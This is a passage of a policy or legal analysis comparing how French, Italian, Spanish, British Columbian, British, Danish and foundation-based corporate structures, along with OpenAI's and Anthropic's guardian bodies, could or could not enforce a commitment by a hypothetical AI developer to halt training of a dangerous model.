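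Tessonne would also lose both the nullity clause and any unanimity rule if it became an SA to list its shares. A listing is a realistic prospect for a successful developer. AASSDN's *Finances : La pépite française Mistral AI s’apprête à conquérir la Bourse* (2025), which reproduces a press article, quotes Mensch as saying that a listing was "of course" the plan, though he gave no date. The founders could require unanimity for the conversion too, but investors who expect to sell their shares through a listing would be reluctant to agree.

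An amendment would leave little of the obligation. Someone who could prove a loss from the earlier breach might still claim damages, and the register would show that Tessonne had removed the clause. Tessonne could replace the halt with "promoting responsible artificial intelligence" and remain a société à mission, because the law requires only that the statutes contain some objective.

### What the status would still add

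A supporter of the status could fairly reply that no legal form survives owners determined to abandon it, and that this one still gives outsiders more than most AI developers do now.

The promise would be in a public document that managers cannot edit, unlike Anthropic's scaling policy. To remove a safety rule, Tessonne's managers would have to call a meeting and ask the shareholders to vote for its removal, which would attract embarrassing attention from staff, customers and the press. But the shareholders would have the most to gain from removing the rule.

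The committee's right to documents may be more valuable. A committee with a good AI researcher on it could ask for test results in the middle of a run. Delaware public benefit corporation status does not by itself give any outsider that right. The committee could also question managers before they had committed to an interpretation. But it has to know when to ask, and the managers may have chosen members who will not ask.

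A negative opinion from the verifier would also be awkward for Tessonne, which would have to keep it on its website, where a bank, a public buyer or a prospective employee might take it seriously. But the opinion would come with a delay, and the verifier would probably be an accountancy or inspection firm with little experience of dangerous AI models, so it would have to rely on the judgment of the outside evaluator or of Tessonne itself.

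French law is clearly more generous than Delaware's only in who can go to court. A competitor or an employee can apply without owning a share, but the court can only remove the company's société à mission title. In Delaware, a shareholder with a large enough stake can in principle obtain an order for the company to change course.

If a developer's managers want to keep the promise, these four features would make a halt easier to explain to investors and the promise harder to forget. The SAS nullity clause and an urgent application are the only parts of the scheme that could stop a run against the managers' wishes.

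### Whether French AI developers use the status

Mistral AI is the most prominent French developer of large models. Mensch told the deputies in May 2026 that it had 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion. With that many employees, it would need a full mission committee if it registered as a société à mission.

Mistral AI does not appear to have written its mission into its statutes, and a mission stated only on a website does not bind the company. Its self-description, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, gives the mission as "to make frontier AI open to all" and to help solve the world's hardest problems. It does not mention a raison d'être in the statutes or the title of société à mission, which companies normally advertise.

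Public records can show whether a French company is a société à mission. INSEE's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), a notice from the national statistics office's business directory, has a line for this status. The notice is for Mistral Informatique, an unrelated computer-maintenance company in Clermont-Ferrand, so its blank line doesn't show whether Mistral AI is a société à mission. Mistral AI's statutes, which it has to file in the company register, would show whether it has adopted a raison d'être without taking the société à mission title.

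Mistral's group does use the SAS form. BODACC's *Annonce n° 1957* (2026), an official notice of a new business, concerns Mistral Compute 9, a single-shareholder SAS with share capital of €1 and Mensch as president. The company's stated activity is buying, renting, installing and servicing computing equipment for AI. A group can therefore easily put its computers in a separate company. If Tessonne's clause bound only the parent, a subsidiary with ordinary statutes might be able to run the training instead, so the clause would have to cover every company that Tessonne controls.

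Some smaller French AI companies are very probably sociétés à mission, since technology is the largest sector among companies with that status. No French developer of large models appears to have put a duty to halt training in its statutes.

Mensch's testimony suggests that Mistral is unlikely to be the first company to write a stop obligation into its statutes. A deputy asked what ethical limits the company had set itself, particularly in defence, and whether Anthropic's model Mythos was as powerful as people said. Mensch replied that a company could not legitimately define the ethical framework itself, and that Mistral worked within a democratically legitimate one. He was talking mainly about how armies use Mistral's products, and a company that limits its own training claims no authority over its customers. But his reasoning also supports leaving thresholds to legislators. On Mythos, he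 said that an American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur" (marketing based on fear), and that Mistral's own models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos.

Mistral's business model would also make a stop obligation harder to apply after release. Mensch said that the company had begun by releasing its models for anyone to modify and run where they liked. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so an open model would have to be halted before release.

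## Purpose-company laws in Italy, Spain, Canada and Britain

Tessonne's founders could incorporate outside France. Italy, Spain and the Canadian province of British Columbia have purpose-company laws that, like the French one, leave shareholders in control. But in Britain, a public regulator can remove the directors of a community interest company and put someone else in charge. The same five questions apply to each law, covering amendments, directors, monitoring, access to the courts and remedies.

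### Italy and the competition authority

Italy created the *società benefit* in nine paragraphs of its budget law for 2016. Parliament took its inspiration from North America, according to *Le società benefit (Parte III)* (Bauco, Castellani and colleagues, 2017), a study for the Italian accountants' research foundation. A company of any form can adopt the status by adding aims of "common benefit" to its statutes. Its directors must then balance these aims against the interests of the shareholders and of the people the business affects. The company appoints a responsible person, the role that inspired France's mission referent, and publishes an annual report measuring its impact against an external standard. No outside body has to verify the report.

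Shareholders still elect and dismiss the directors, and they can remove the aims with the same majority as any other amendment. Directors who neglect the balance may breach their duties, but the ordinary rules on directors' liability apply.

Italy's law is unusual in giving a role to the competition authority, the Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato. According to Felicità Pubblica's *Società benefit*, a company that does not pursue its aims comes under the rules on misleading advertising and the Consumer Code, which the authority enforces. The authority can open a case without waiting for a verifier's opinion or a competitor's application. It can fine a company up to €500,000 for misleading other businesses and up to €10 million for an unfair practice towards consumers. Parliament gave it no extra money for this work.

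If Tessonne were an Italian company that advertised its promise to halt dangerous models but kept training one, the authority could fine it and order it to stop making the claim, but could not order it to stop the training. There appears to be no published decision in which the authority penalised a società benefit for neglecting its common benefit.

Italy's ordinary company law may be more useful. In a share company, a director who was absent or voted against a board decision has ninety days to challenge it for breaching the statutes. The board of statutory auditors, which supervises the directors, has the same right. The court can suspend the decision during the challenge. Shareholders can challenge a board decision only if it damages their own rights.

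If Tessonne's board voted to continue the run, a single dissenting director could therefore challenge the vote in court, on a ground that French law excludes for an SA. The director would have this right in any share company whose statutes contained the clause, whether or not it was a società benefit.

### Spain's unfinished law

Spain recognised the *sociedad de beneficio e interés común*, or company of benefit and common interest, in 2022. The provision is one of several additions at the end of a law on creating and expanding businesses. Its title in the official gazette, BOE (2022), refers only to "recognition" of these companies. A company qualifies if its statutes commit it to a positive social and environmental impact and to greater transparency and accountability. It must also consider the relevant stakeholders in its decisions.

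The provision leaves the criteria, and the method for verifying a company's performance, to a later regulation, which the government appears not to have issued. A Spanish company can therefore adopt the wording, but no official procedure exists to confirm that it qualifies for the name. The provision contains no sanction, and there appear to have been no enforcement cases. González Sánchez, who teaches commercial law at CEU Cardenal Herrera University, points out that the law does not class these companies as social enterprises and that their design doesn't fully fit the principles of social enterprise.

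As in Italy, a stop obligation would depend more on general company law. Shareholders with 1 per cent of a Spanish company can challenge a board decision that breaches the statutes, if they act within thirty days of learning about it. At Mistral AI's valuation, that stake would be worth €120 million, and a founder or early investor might well hold that much. But the clause would be easier to delete than in France, because a simple majority can amend an SA's statutes if more than half of its capital is represented at the meeting.

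### British Columbia's benefit company

On 30 June 2020, British Columbia became the first Canadian province to allow benefit companies, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *British Columbia Introduces Benefit Companies*. The rules are in Part 2.3 of the province's *Business Corporations Act* (2002). A benefit company commits itself to operating in a "responsible and sustainable manner" and to promoting public benefits specified in its articles. Directors must balance these commitments against their ordinary duty to act in the company's best interests.

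Every year the directors assess the company against a standard written by an independent body, and they publish the results. Under the Act, nobody connected to the company may control that body, and it must disclose where its money comes from and how it weights its criteria. But the directors choose the standard and do the assessment themselves, and no outsider has to check it. Tessonne's directors could therefore choose a standard on energy use and employment that has no section on dangerous models.

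The Act also restricts lawsuits over these rules to shareholders who hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a public company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors owe no duty under the rules to the people the company affects or to those with an interest in its public benefit, and a court cannot award damages. These limits closely resemble Delaware's.

Some Canadian lawyers think the law made matters worse. Blaney McMurtry's *Dennis Tobin quoted in The Globe and Mail*, a law firm's copy of a newspaper article, reports their view that Canadian directors already had to consider employees, consumers and the environment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008. These lawyers consider the new law unnecessary and think it could restrict who can hold a company liable. The Act supports part of this criticism, since it bars claims by the people the mission is meant to help.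 But it bars only claims about the new duties, so someone injured by a company could still sue for negligence.

The general part of the Act offers a better tool than the province's benefit-company rules. A company must not carry on business that its articles forbid, and a shareholder with any number of shares can ask a court to restrain a company that has broken its articles or is about to. If Tessonne's articles said "the company must not train a model that has crossed the threshold", a shareholder who learned of the test results could apply before the next day's training. The court could also let a suitable outsider apply. Tessonne's founders would do better to write the halt as a restriction on the company's business than to list it as a public benefit, because a claim over the benefit would need 2 per cent of the shares.

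Two-thirds of the votes cast are normally enough to end benefit-company status. Shareholders who object can require the company to buy their shares at fair value. If holders of a tenth of a $10 billion developer objected, it would have to pay them $1 billion. The benefit-company rules give shareholders this right only when a company adopts or drops the status, not when it keeps the status but replaces its public benefit with a vaguer one. The general company rules give them a similar right when the company loosens a restriction on its business, which is another reason to draft the halt as such a restriction. No court appears to have enforced a benefit company's commitments in a reported case.

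### How xAI dropped its status in Nevada

xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for thirteen months, which shows how easily a company can give up that status. Nevada's benefit corporation resembles Delaware's public benefit corporation but has a broader requirement, a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. When xAI gave up the status, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning, in his view, its founding mission.

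The change attracted almost no attention until August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. No shareholder is known to have objected. Requiring a two-thirds or even three-quarters vote gives little protection in a private company with a dominant owner, because the person who adopted the mission usually has the votes to remove it. xAI's articles included no promise to stop anything, so the case shows how easily owners can remove the status but not how they would treat a costly obligation.

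### What Britain's regulator can order

Britain's community interest company, or CIC, dates from 2005. The government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* describes a CIC's purpose as primarily community benefit, not private profit, and gives the example of a café whose profits support a specific cause. A CIC can have shareholders or be a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares and whose members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails.

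Part 2 of the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* created both the CIC and its regulator. The regulator decides whether a company may register, and asks whether a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community. A French registrar checks only that the statutes contain the right clauses. The British test is easy to pass because "might" leaves room for disagreement, and a company developing AI for medical research would probably meet it.

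The regulator can investigate any CIC, order an audit of its accounts or sue in its name. To intervene in how a company is run, the regulator must think it necessary for one of four reasons:

1. there has been misconduct or mismanagement in the company's administration;
2. the company's property needs protection, or someone must make sure the company uses it properly;
3. the company no longer meets the community interest test;
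4. the company is doing nothing to pursue its community objects.

The regulator can then appoint a director, whatever the articles say, and the company cannot remove that person. The regulator can also remove a director after fourteen days' notice, or suspend one for up to a year. It can appoint a manager to take over the directors' functions, and it can forbid the company to make certain transactions or payments without consent. Anyone who breaks such a ban commits an offence.

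Suppose Tessonne were a CIC and its directors continued the training run in October 2028. The third and fourth reasons would be hard to use, because a reasonable person might still think the company benefits the community, and it would still be pursuing its other objects. But a deliberate breach of the articles could count as misconduct. The regulator could appoint a manager, who could halt the run on the first day. A ban on payments would work if Tessonne rented its computers, but not if it owned them. Tessonne could appeal, but only by arguing that the regulator had made a material error of law or fact.

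None of the other purpose-company laws lets an outsider do this. The regulator could also sue the directors in the company's name, which a company rarely does itself. But the regulator has no duty to use these powers, and the Act allows it to intervene only to the extent necessary "to maintain confidence in community interest companies", which is a different aim from preventing a dangerous model.

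CIC status is also much harder to give up than its counterparts in the other countries. A CIC must either dissolve or become a charity or, if regulations allow it, a registered society, a form that cooperatives use. Its shareholders could not vote to make it an ordinary company, which is what xAI became. With three-quarters of the votes, they could still remove a stop obligation from the articles while the company remained a CIC, unless the founders had made that clause harder to change.

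### How often the regulator has intervened

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) counts 37,081 community interest companies (CICs) at the end of March 2025. The regulator received 36 complaints about CICs that year, including seven about confusion between CICs and charities. It opened no formal investigation and spent £380,212, or about £10 per company.

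Civil Society's *One in nine complaints to Fundraising Regulator are about CICs* reports 34 complaints and no formal investigation in an earlier year. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, found the same statement in previous annual reports. In its 2022–23 report, the regulator called this a "fantastic achievement". The regulator does not appear to have removed a CIC's director or appointed a manager in any published case.

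The Regulator of Community Interest Companies commits to "light touch regulation" in *Regulator's status, role, function and location*. David Dawes, then a board member of the trade body Social Enterprise UK, said in Civil Society's *SEUK concerned about CIC regulation* that the office had interpreted this as "not getting involved at all". Sara Burgess, the regulator at the time, rejected that portrayal and said she took all concerns seriously. Outsiders can't measure the office's informal work, because some problems may end after an informal letter and the office will not confirm or deny whether it is investigating a particular company.

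Preston suspects that few people complain because few know the CIC regulator exists. The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable collections, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025, twice as many as the CIC regulator did. Andy King became CIC regulator in February 2026. He also runs Companies House, which registers more than five million businesses, and has nine colleagues to help him with CICs. According to Enterprise Nation's *Government proposes merging Community Interest Companies regulator with Companies House* (2025), the government plans to merge the two offices to cut administrative costs.

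The record partly reflects the kind of companies on the register. The latest annual report profiles a repair café, a youth exercise scheme and an outdoor swimming group. An AI developer that ignored its own safety limits would attract far more complaints and political pressure than any of these. But the office would need to understand the test results within days and might then have to defend its order against a company with better lawyers, and its annual budget might not cover one such case.

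### Why investors would avoid a CIC

A CIC is subject to an asset lock, a set of restrictions on what it can give its shareholders. The Act forbids it to distribute assets to members unless regulations allow it, and the regulations allow total dividends of up to 35 per cent of distributable profits. If the company closes, shareholders get back no more than they paid for their shares, and anything left goes to a charity or another CIC.

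Suppose investors had put £2 billion into Tessonne as a CIC, and it grew to be worth £12 billion. If it sold its business and closed, the investors would get their £2 billion back and £10 billion would go to another body with an asset lock. From £400 million of distributable profit in a year, it could pay them £140 million, or 7 per cent of what they had invested. That might satisfy the owner of a toll road, but investors in AI developers accept a high risk of losing everything because they hope to multiply their money. They could sell their shares, but the buyer would face the same limits and would not pay much more than they had. Share options would be worth little to employees for the same reason.

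Borrowing doesn't solve the problem. Interest on loans is currently capped at 20 per cent when it depends on the company's results, according to MyLawyer, a legal-information site. Lenders would also be reluctant to lend billions to a company whose main asset might be a model it had promised not to use.

The Regulator of Community Interest Companies consulted on the limits in 2013, and the government later removed a separate cap on dividends per share. The government kept the 35 per cent cap and the asset lock, because without them a community interest company would be hard to tell from an ordinary company.

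The asset lock would help protect a stop obligation, because investors who can't earn a fortune from a model have less reason to press the directors to continue training it. But the same limit makes them unlikely to invest, so the CIC suits a research institute with public or charitable money better than a company that has to compete for computing power.

An ordinary British company avoids these limits and can still adopt a stop clause. Its articles can restrict what it does, and any shareholder can ask a court to restrain directors from exceeding their powers. Founders can require more than the usual three-quarters vote to change the clause, though the shareholders can always change it if they all agree. No public regulator would be involved.

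### DeepMind's talks with Google

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, is the only AI laboratory known to have tried to adopt a British legal form for reasons of this kind. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that its managers had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure. The founders believed that a single company should not control the powerful AI they were trying to build. One structure they considered was a company limited by guarantee, which charities often use.

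In that form, DeepMind would have had no shares for Google to own. Its members would have elected the directors, so its independence would have depended on who the members were. Google would probably have remained its main source of money and computers, which could have given it influence without a vote. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed.

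DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. No public account reports that the negotiations covered a duty to stop, or that DeepMind wanted to become a CIC. The founders had sold the company seven years earlier and needed Google's consent to change its structure. They might have got further if they had settled the structure before the sale, though that would have made DeepMind less attractive to buyers.

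### The six laws compared

| Law | Who can change the text | Who chooses the directors | Who checks compliance | Who can take action | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: société à mission | Two-thirds of votes cast in an SA; an SAS sets its own majority | Shareholders in an SA; the statutes decide in an SAS | Mission committee and independent verifier | The prosecutor or any interested person, over the title | Loss of the title; possible annulment in an SAS with a nullity clause |
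| Delaware: public benefit corporation | A simple majority, unless the charter requires more | Shareholders, or a class named in the charter | No outside body | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of shares if listed | An order to change course |
| Italy: società benefit | Shareholders, by the usual majority for amendments | Shareholders | The company, against an external standard; the competition authority | The competition authority; dissenting directors and statutory auditors | A fine and an end to the misleading claim; annulment of a board decision |
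| Spain: company of benefit and common interest | A simple majority in an SA if over half the capital attends | Shareholders | No outside body until the government issues a regulation | Directors, or shareholders with 1% | Annulment of a board decision |
| British Columbia: benefit company | Usually two-thirds of votes cast | Shareholders | The directors, against an outside standard | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of shares if public; any shareholder if the articles forbid the activity | An order to comply, but no damages for breach of the benefit duties |
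| Britain: community interest company | Three-quarters of votes cast, but the company cannot return to ordinary status | Shareholders or members; the regulator can add or remove directors | The regulator | The regulator; any member, if directors exceed their powers | A new director or manager, or a ban on payments; a court order restraining the directors |

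## Foundations, trusts and guardian boards that hold the votes

In most purpose companies the shareholders still choose the directors, and committees and verifiers can only report to them. Founders who want stronger protection can give votes to a guardian body, such as a foundation, a trust or a special board. The guardian may appoint directors, veto certain decisions or both, and its members usually choose their own successors.

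### Danish foundations and their supervisor

For more than a century, Danish founders have given shares in their companies to foundations and written the foundations' charters. A foundation has no owners, so nobody, including the founder, can take the shares back.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but controls it with about three-quarters of the votes, because its shares carry more votes than the listed ones. It also appoints a majority of the directors, according to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. One of the foundation's four objectives is to give the company a stable basis, and the other three concern medical research, diabetes care in hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter point out that the foundation's control deters takeover bids and makes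 campaigns by hedge funds "all but impossible".

The Danish Business Authority supervises these foundations. A foundation's board needs the authority's consent to amend the charter, and the authority can remove a board member for serious misconduct. It checks that the board follows the charter and the law but does not judge whether the board's business decisions are wise.

Suppose the founders of Tessonne, the invented AI developer, gave most of its votes to a Danish foundation whose charter required a halt when a model crossed the danger threshold. Investors could not vote to remove this requirement, and the foundation could not drop it without a public body's consent. But the foundation would normally act by electing directors. If the directors ignored the threshold, it would have to call a shareholders' meeting to replace them, which could take weeks of a sixteen-week training run.

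### Veto shares

Some founders want to keep control and need a guardian only to stop a later owner from undoing the company's rules. The Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership, holds veto shares in such companies. The shares typically carry about 1 per cent of the votes and let the foundation block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that separate control from profit. The search engine Ecosia adopted a version of this model in 2018.

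Tessonne could give such a foundation a single share, and Tessonne's statutes could require the foundation's consent to any amendment of the stop clause. Investors would keep all their profits, and the founders would not have to give their company away.

But a veto only blocks changes, so the foundation could not use it if Tessonne's chief executive ignored the clause without amending it. The foundation could sue as a shareholder but, like any other claimant, would have difficulty showing that it had suffered harm.

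### The French and German versions

The PACTE law also created the *fonds de pérennité*, a fund to which founders can irrevocably give a company's shares, receiving nothing in return. The fund must use its votes and income to support the company's long-term economic survival, and it can also support causes of general interest. It has a board of at least three people and a separate committee that advises on managing the shares. If the shares give the fund control of the company, it normally cannot sell them, though a court can allow a sale when the company's survival requires it. The prefect, the state's local representative, oversees the fund and can ask a court to dissolve it if it is seriously dysfunctional.

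Few founders appear to have used the *fonds de pérennité*. French inheritance law reserves part of a parent's estate for the children, which limits how much of a company a parent can give away. A gift to the fonds also does not receive the full tax exemption available to charitable endowments.

The fund's economic purpose could also conflict with a stop obligation. If a long halt threatened to bankrupt Tessonne, the fund's board might conclude that it had to oppose it. Founders could reduce this risk by adding the prevention of AI disasters to the fund's statutes as a general-interest mission, though the board would still have to reconcile the two aims.

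German reformers have proposed a company form that needs no foundation, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*, or company with locked assets. Its members would have votes but no right to the profits, and those who left would get back only what they had paid in. Members would pass control to chosen successors instead of selling it. Supporters see the form as a cheaper alternative to a foundation for small and medium-sized businesses. Critics object that a permanent lock would bind later generations to a decision that might no longer make sense.

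The coalition that took office in Germany in May 2025 promised to create the form, but Parliament does not appear to have passed a law on it by October 2026. The lock would remove one motive for breaking a stop promise, since nobody could get rich from the model. It would not commit the company to any particular purpose, so members could still choose to keep training out of ambition or fear of a rival.

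### How foundation-owned companies perform

Most of the research on these companies is Danish. In 2018 Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several colleagues reported that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than companies with other owners. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote Thomsen's figure that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies survive for forty years, against about 10 per cent of others. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of ownership, because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded.

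According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, research has found that companies controlled by foundations are relatively profitable. They seem to do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's virtual owners.

The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate maker and uses its income to support a school, shows what this kind of ownership can cost. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell the company, and its shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because of its likely effect on the local community. The trustees dropped the plan, and the shares fell to $65. The law professors Klick and Sitkoff, whose study Fried and Reiter cite, compared these price changes with those that movements in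 the wider market would have predicted. They estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. Their estimate leaves out any benefit to the town from keeping the company.

None of this evidence concerns a company whose purpose required it to give up a large profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation and Hershey's trust both need dividends to fund their charitable work, so their financial interests are much the same as those of other shareholders.

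### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, the consumer-goods group, agreed to a guardian board when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and the nine independent directors elected and removed one another. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's historical social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand, and they could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways they reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

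The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract after 2022. The independent directors wanted this, but the chief executive added, against their wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Several American states then sold Unilever shares or bonds from their pension funds, and the licensee sued.

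In June 2022, Unilever bypassed Ben & Jerry's independent board and settled the licensee's claim by giving him the indefinite right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The directors sued Unilever, settled in December 2022 and sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked their public statements. Unilever denied the claims.

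In 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors left because they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct, so the board had only two members, both company appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

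The guardians had a contract and a majority of the board, but Unilever employed the staff, ran the website and controlled the money. A guardian of an AI developer could have the same problem if it had a veto over a model's release but the parent company owned the model and the computers. The parent might then license the model to another company.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's guardians, the directors of its non-profit, had more power than Ben & Jerry's. They chose their own successors and fully controlled the subsidiary that ran the business. OpenAI had warned investors that they could lose their whole investment and should think of it "in the spirit of a donation".

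On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to press reports, they also worried that he was commercialising products too quickly. Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, resigned in protest.

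Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary but learned of the decision only minutes before it was announced. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital pressed privately for Altman's return. On the Sunday the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days, and Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman a new research team. By Monday 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

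An OpenAI executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company fail. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. But on 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and all the remaining directors except D'Angelo left.

The board lost to what *Amoral Drift* calls "superstakeholders", those who gain from the company's profits and are hard for it to replace, such as employees with shares and large technology partners.

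Directors who ordered a halt to AI training could face the same threat. They would be in a better position than OpenAI's directors, who gave staff little explanation, if they could cite a published threshold and a test result. It is not known whether staff would accept a well-explained halt if a rival was offering them jobs.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. It has these powers over the new public benefit corporation:

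- It appoints all the company's directors and can remove any of them. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.
- It can veto changes to the company's public benefit and certain major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

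The Delaware Department of Justice lists other commitments that OpenAI made to the state's attorney general. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year of the reorganisation, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. The attorney general receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

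These powers go further than any French mission committee's, because the OpenAI committee can stop a release without asking the shareholders. They still fall short of a stop obligation, because the committee has no stated duty to halt a model at a particular threshold. The undertakings also don't mention halting training. The committee oversees safety in model development, so it might be able to suspend training to reduce risk, but OpenAI has not published the document that describes its powers more fully.

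Not For Private Gain, the coalition that opposed the original plan, considers the committee's power the most important improvement on that plan. The coalition worries that the Foundation may not act as a separate check, because almost all its directors also run the company. It also worries that the Foundation has a financial reason to favour speed, because the Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years.

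### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's guardian is a trust that holds a special class of shares with the right to elect directors but almost no right to profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on its design, describes how it works. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and can ask for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

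The Trust's right to elect directors grew as Anthropic raised money. According to Fried and Reiter, it had appointed four of the seven directors as of April 2026. One of the four was Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, so the Trust's majority depended on a senior manager. The Trust had only three trustees in January 2026, although it has room for five.

Four votes alone are not enough for some decisions, which need either 61 per cent of the directors, meaning five out of seven, or the vote of a director elected by certain investors. Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists these decisions. Fried and Reiter think the rule could leave the Trust's directors with little more than the power to block decisions. That power might be enough for a stop obligation if each large training run needed the board's approval, because four directors could then refuse to approve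 a run.

The Trust cannot itself halt a model, and the company's directors must still balance the mission against shareholders' interests when they make decisions about safety. Fried and Reiter write that the Trust cannot veto a change to the company's public benefit, but one of their tables lists this veto among the Trust's powers.

Stockholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Morley and colleagues describe it as a failsafe and say the required majority increases over time, but Anthropic has not disclosed the figure. The seven co-founders each own just under 2 per cent, so if their votes match their shares, they could block an amendment alone only if it needed more than about 86 per cent.

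According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026. New shares would dilute the co-founders' holdings, making it harder for them to protect the Trust. But it is also harder to gather a very large majority from thousands of scattered shareholders than from a few dozen venture funds.

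### A warning from two failures

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who can override investors are dangerous when their mission conflicts with profit. They found only three companies with such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most critics fear that guardians will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nobody can design incentives for serving a mission as vague as benefiting humanity.

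Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the Palestinian territories, but the licensee obtained a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety. He returned, most of those directors left, and several safety-minded researchers left later. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They consider Anthropic's kill switch a sensible limit because trustees who can lose their positions are less likely to act unreasonably.

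Fried told Gioino that the kill switch means guardians can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far". It also weakens a stop obligation, because investors are most likely to want to remove the guardians when a halt is expensive. Fried and Reiter reply that investors would hesitate to do so if humanity really were at risk, partly for fear of public criticism. That depends on investors believing in the danger, and those with the most to lose from a halt may be the hardest to convince.

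The evidence for the warning is thin because two companies are too few to establish a pattern. How much harm the guardians did is also unclear. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion of value around the time of the 2021 announcement, but the company published disappointing results in the same few days. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever also failed in its attempt to buy a large part of the drug maker GSK. If OpenAI's directors acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, his return was a defeat for them but not necessarily for safety. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

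Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper, but other writers draw different lessons from the same events. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the parent company at Ben & Jerry's. It argues that a purpose-driven subsidiary is vulnerable to an unchecked sole shareholder, and proposes giving the parent duties to protect the mission. On this view, the board needed more power. Some supporters of steward ownership blame the way OpenAI applied the idea. Its board had shrunk and had no organised support among staff, and no outside body held a veto share that could have blocked changes to the structure.

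*Amoral Drift* gives more weight to the risk that guardians will give in than to the risk that they will overreach. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 support both concerns, because the directors overreached on Friday and gave in by the following Wednesday. Both risks would be smaller if guardians had a narrow task, such as enforcing a published threshold, and did not have to decide each time what serving "humanity" means.

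### Whether a guardian would have kept Faber

A foundation with most of Danone's votes could have protected Emmanuel Faber from Bluebell and Artisan, because it would have elected the directors. But buying half the company for a foundation in 2020 would have cost roughly $25 billion, going by the value of Artisan's stake. Founders usually have to give a foundation control before they sell most of their shares to the public.

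Even then, Faber might have lost his job, because his predecessor Franck Riboud, the most obvious guardian of Danone's tradition, was reportedly among those who abandoned him.

Novo Nordisk shows that a guardian can be as impatient as an ordinary shareholder. In May 2025, after its share price had fallen by more than half in under a year, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. In October the chairman and six other directors said they would also leave, because they could not agree with the foundation on who should sit on the board. The foundation used its votes to install its own chair as head of the company's board.

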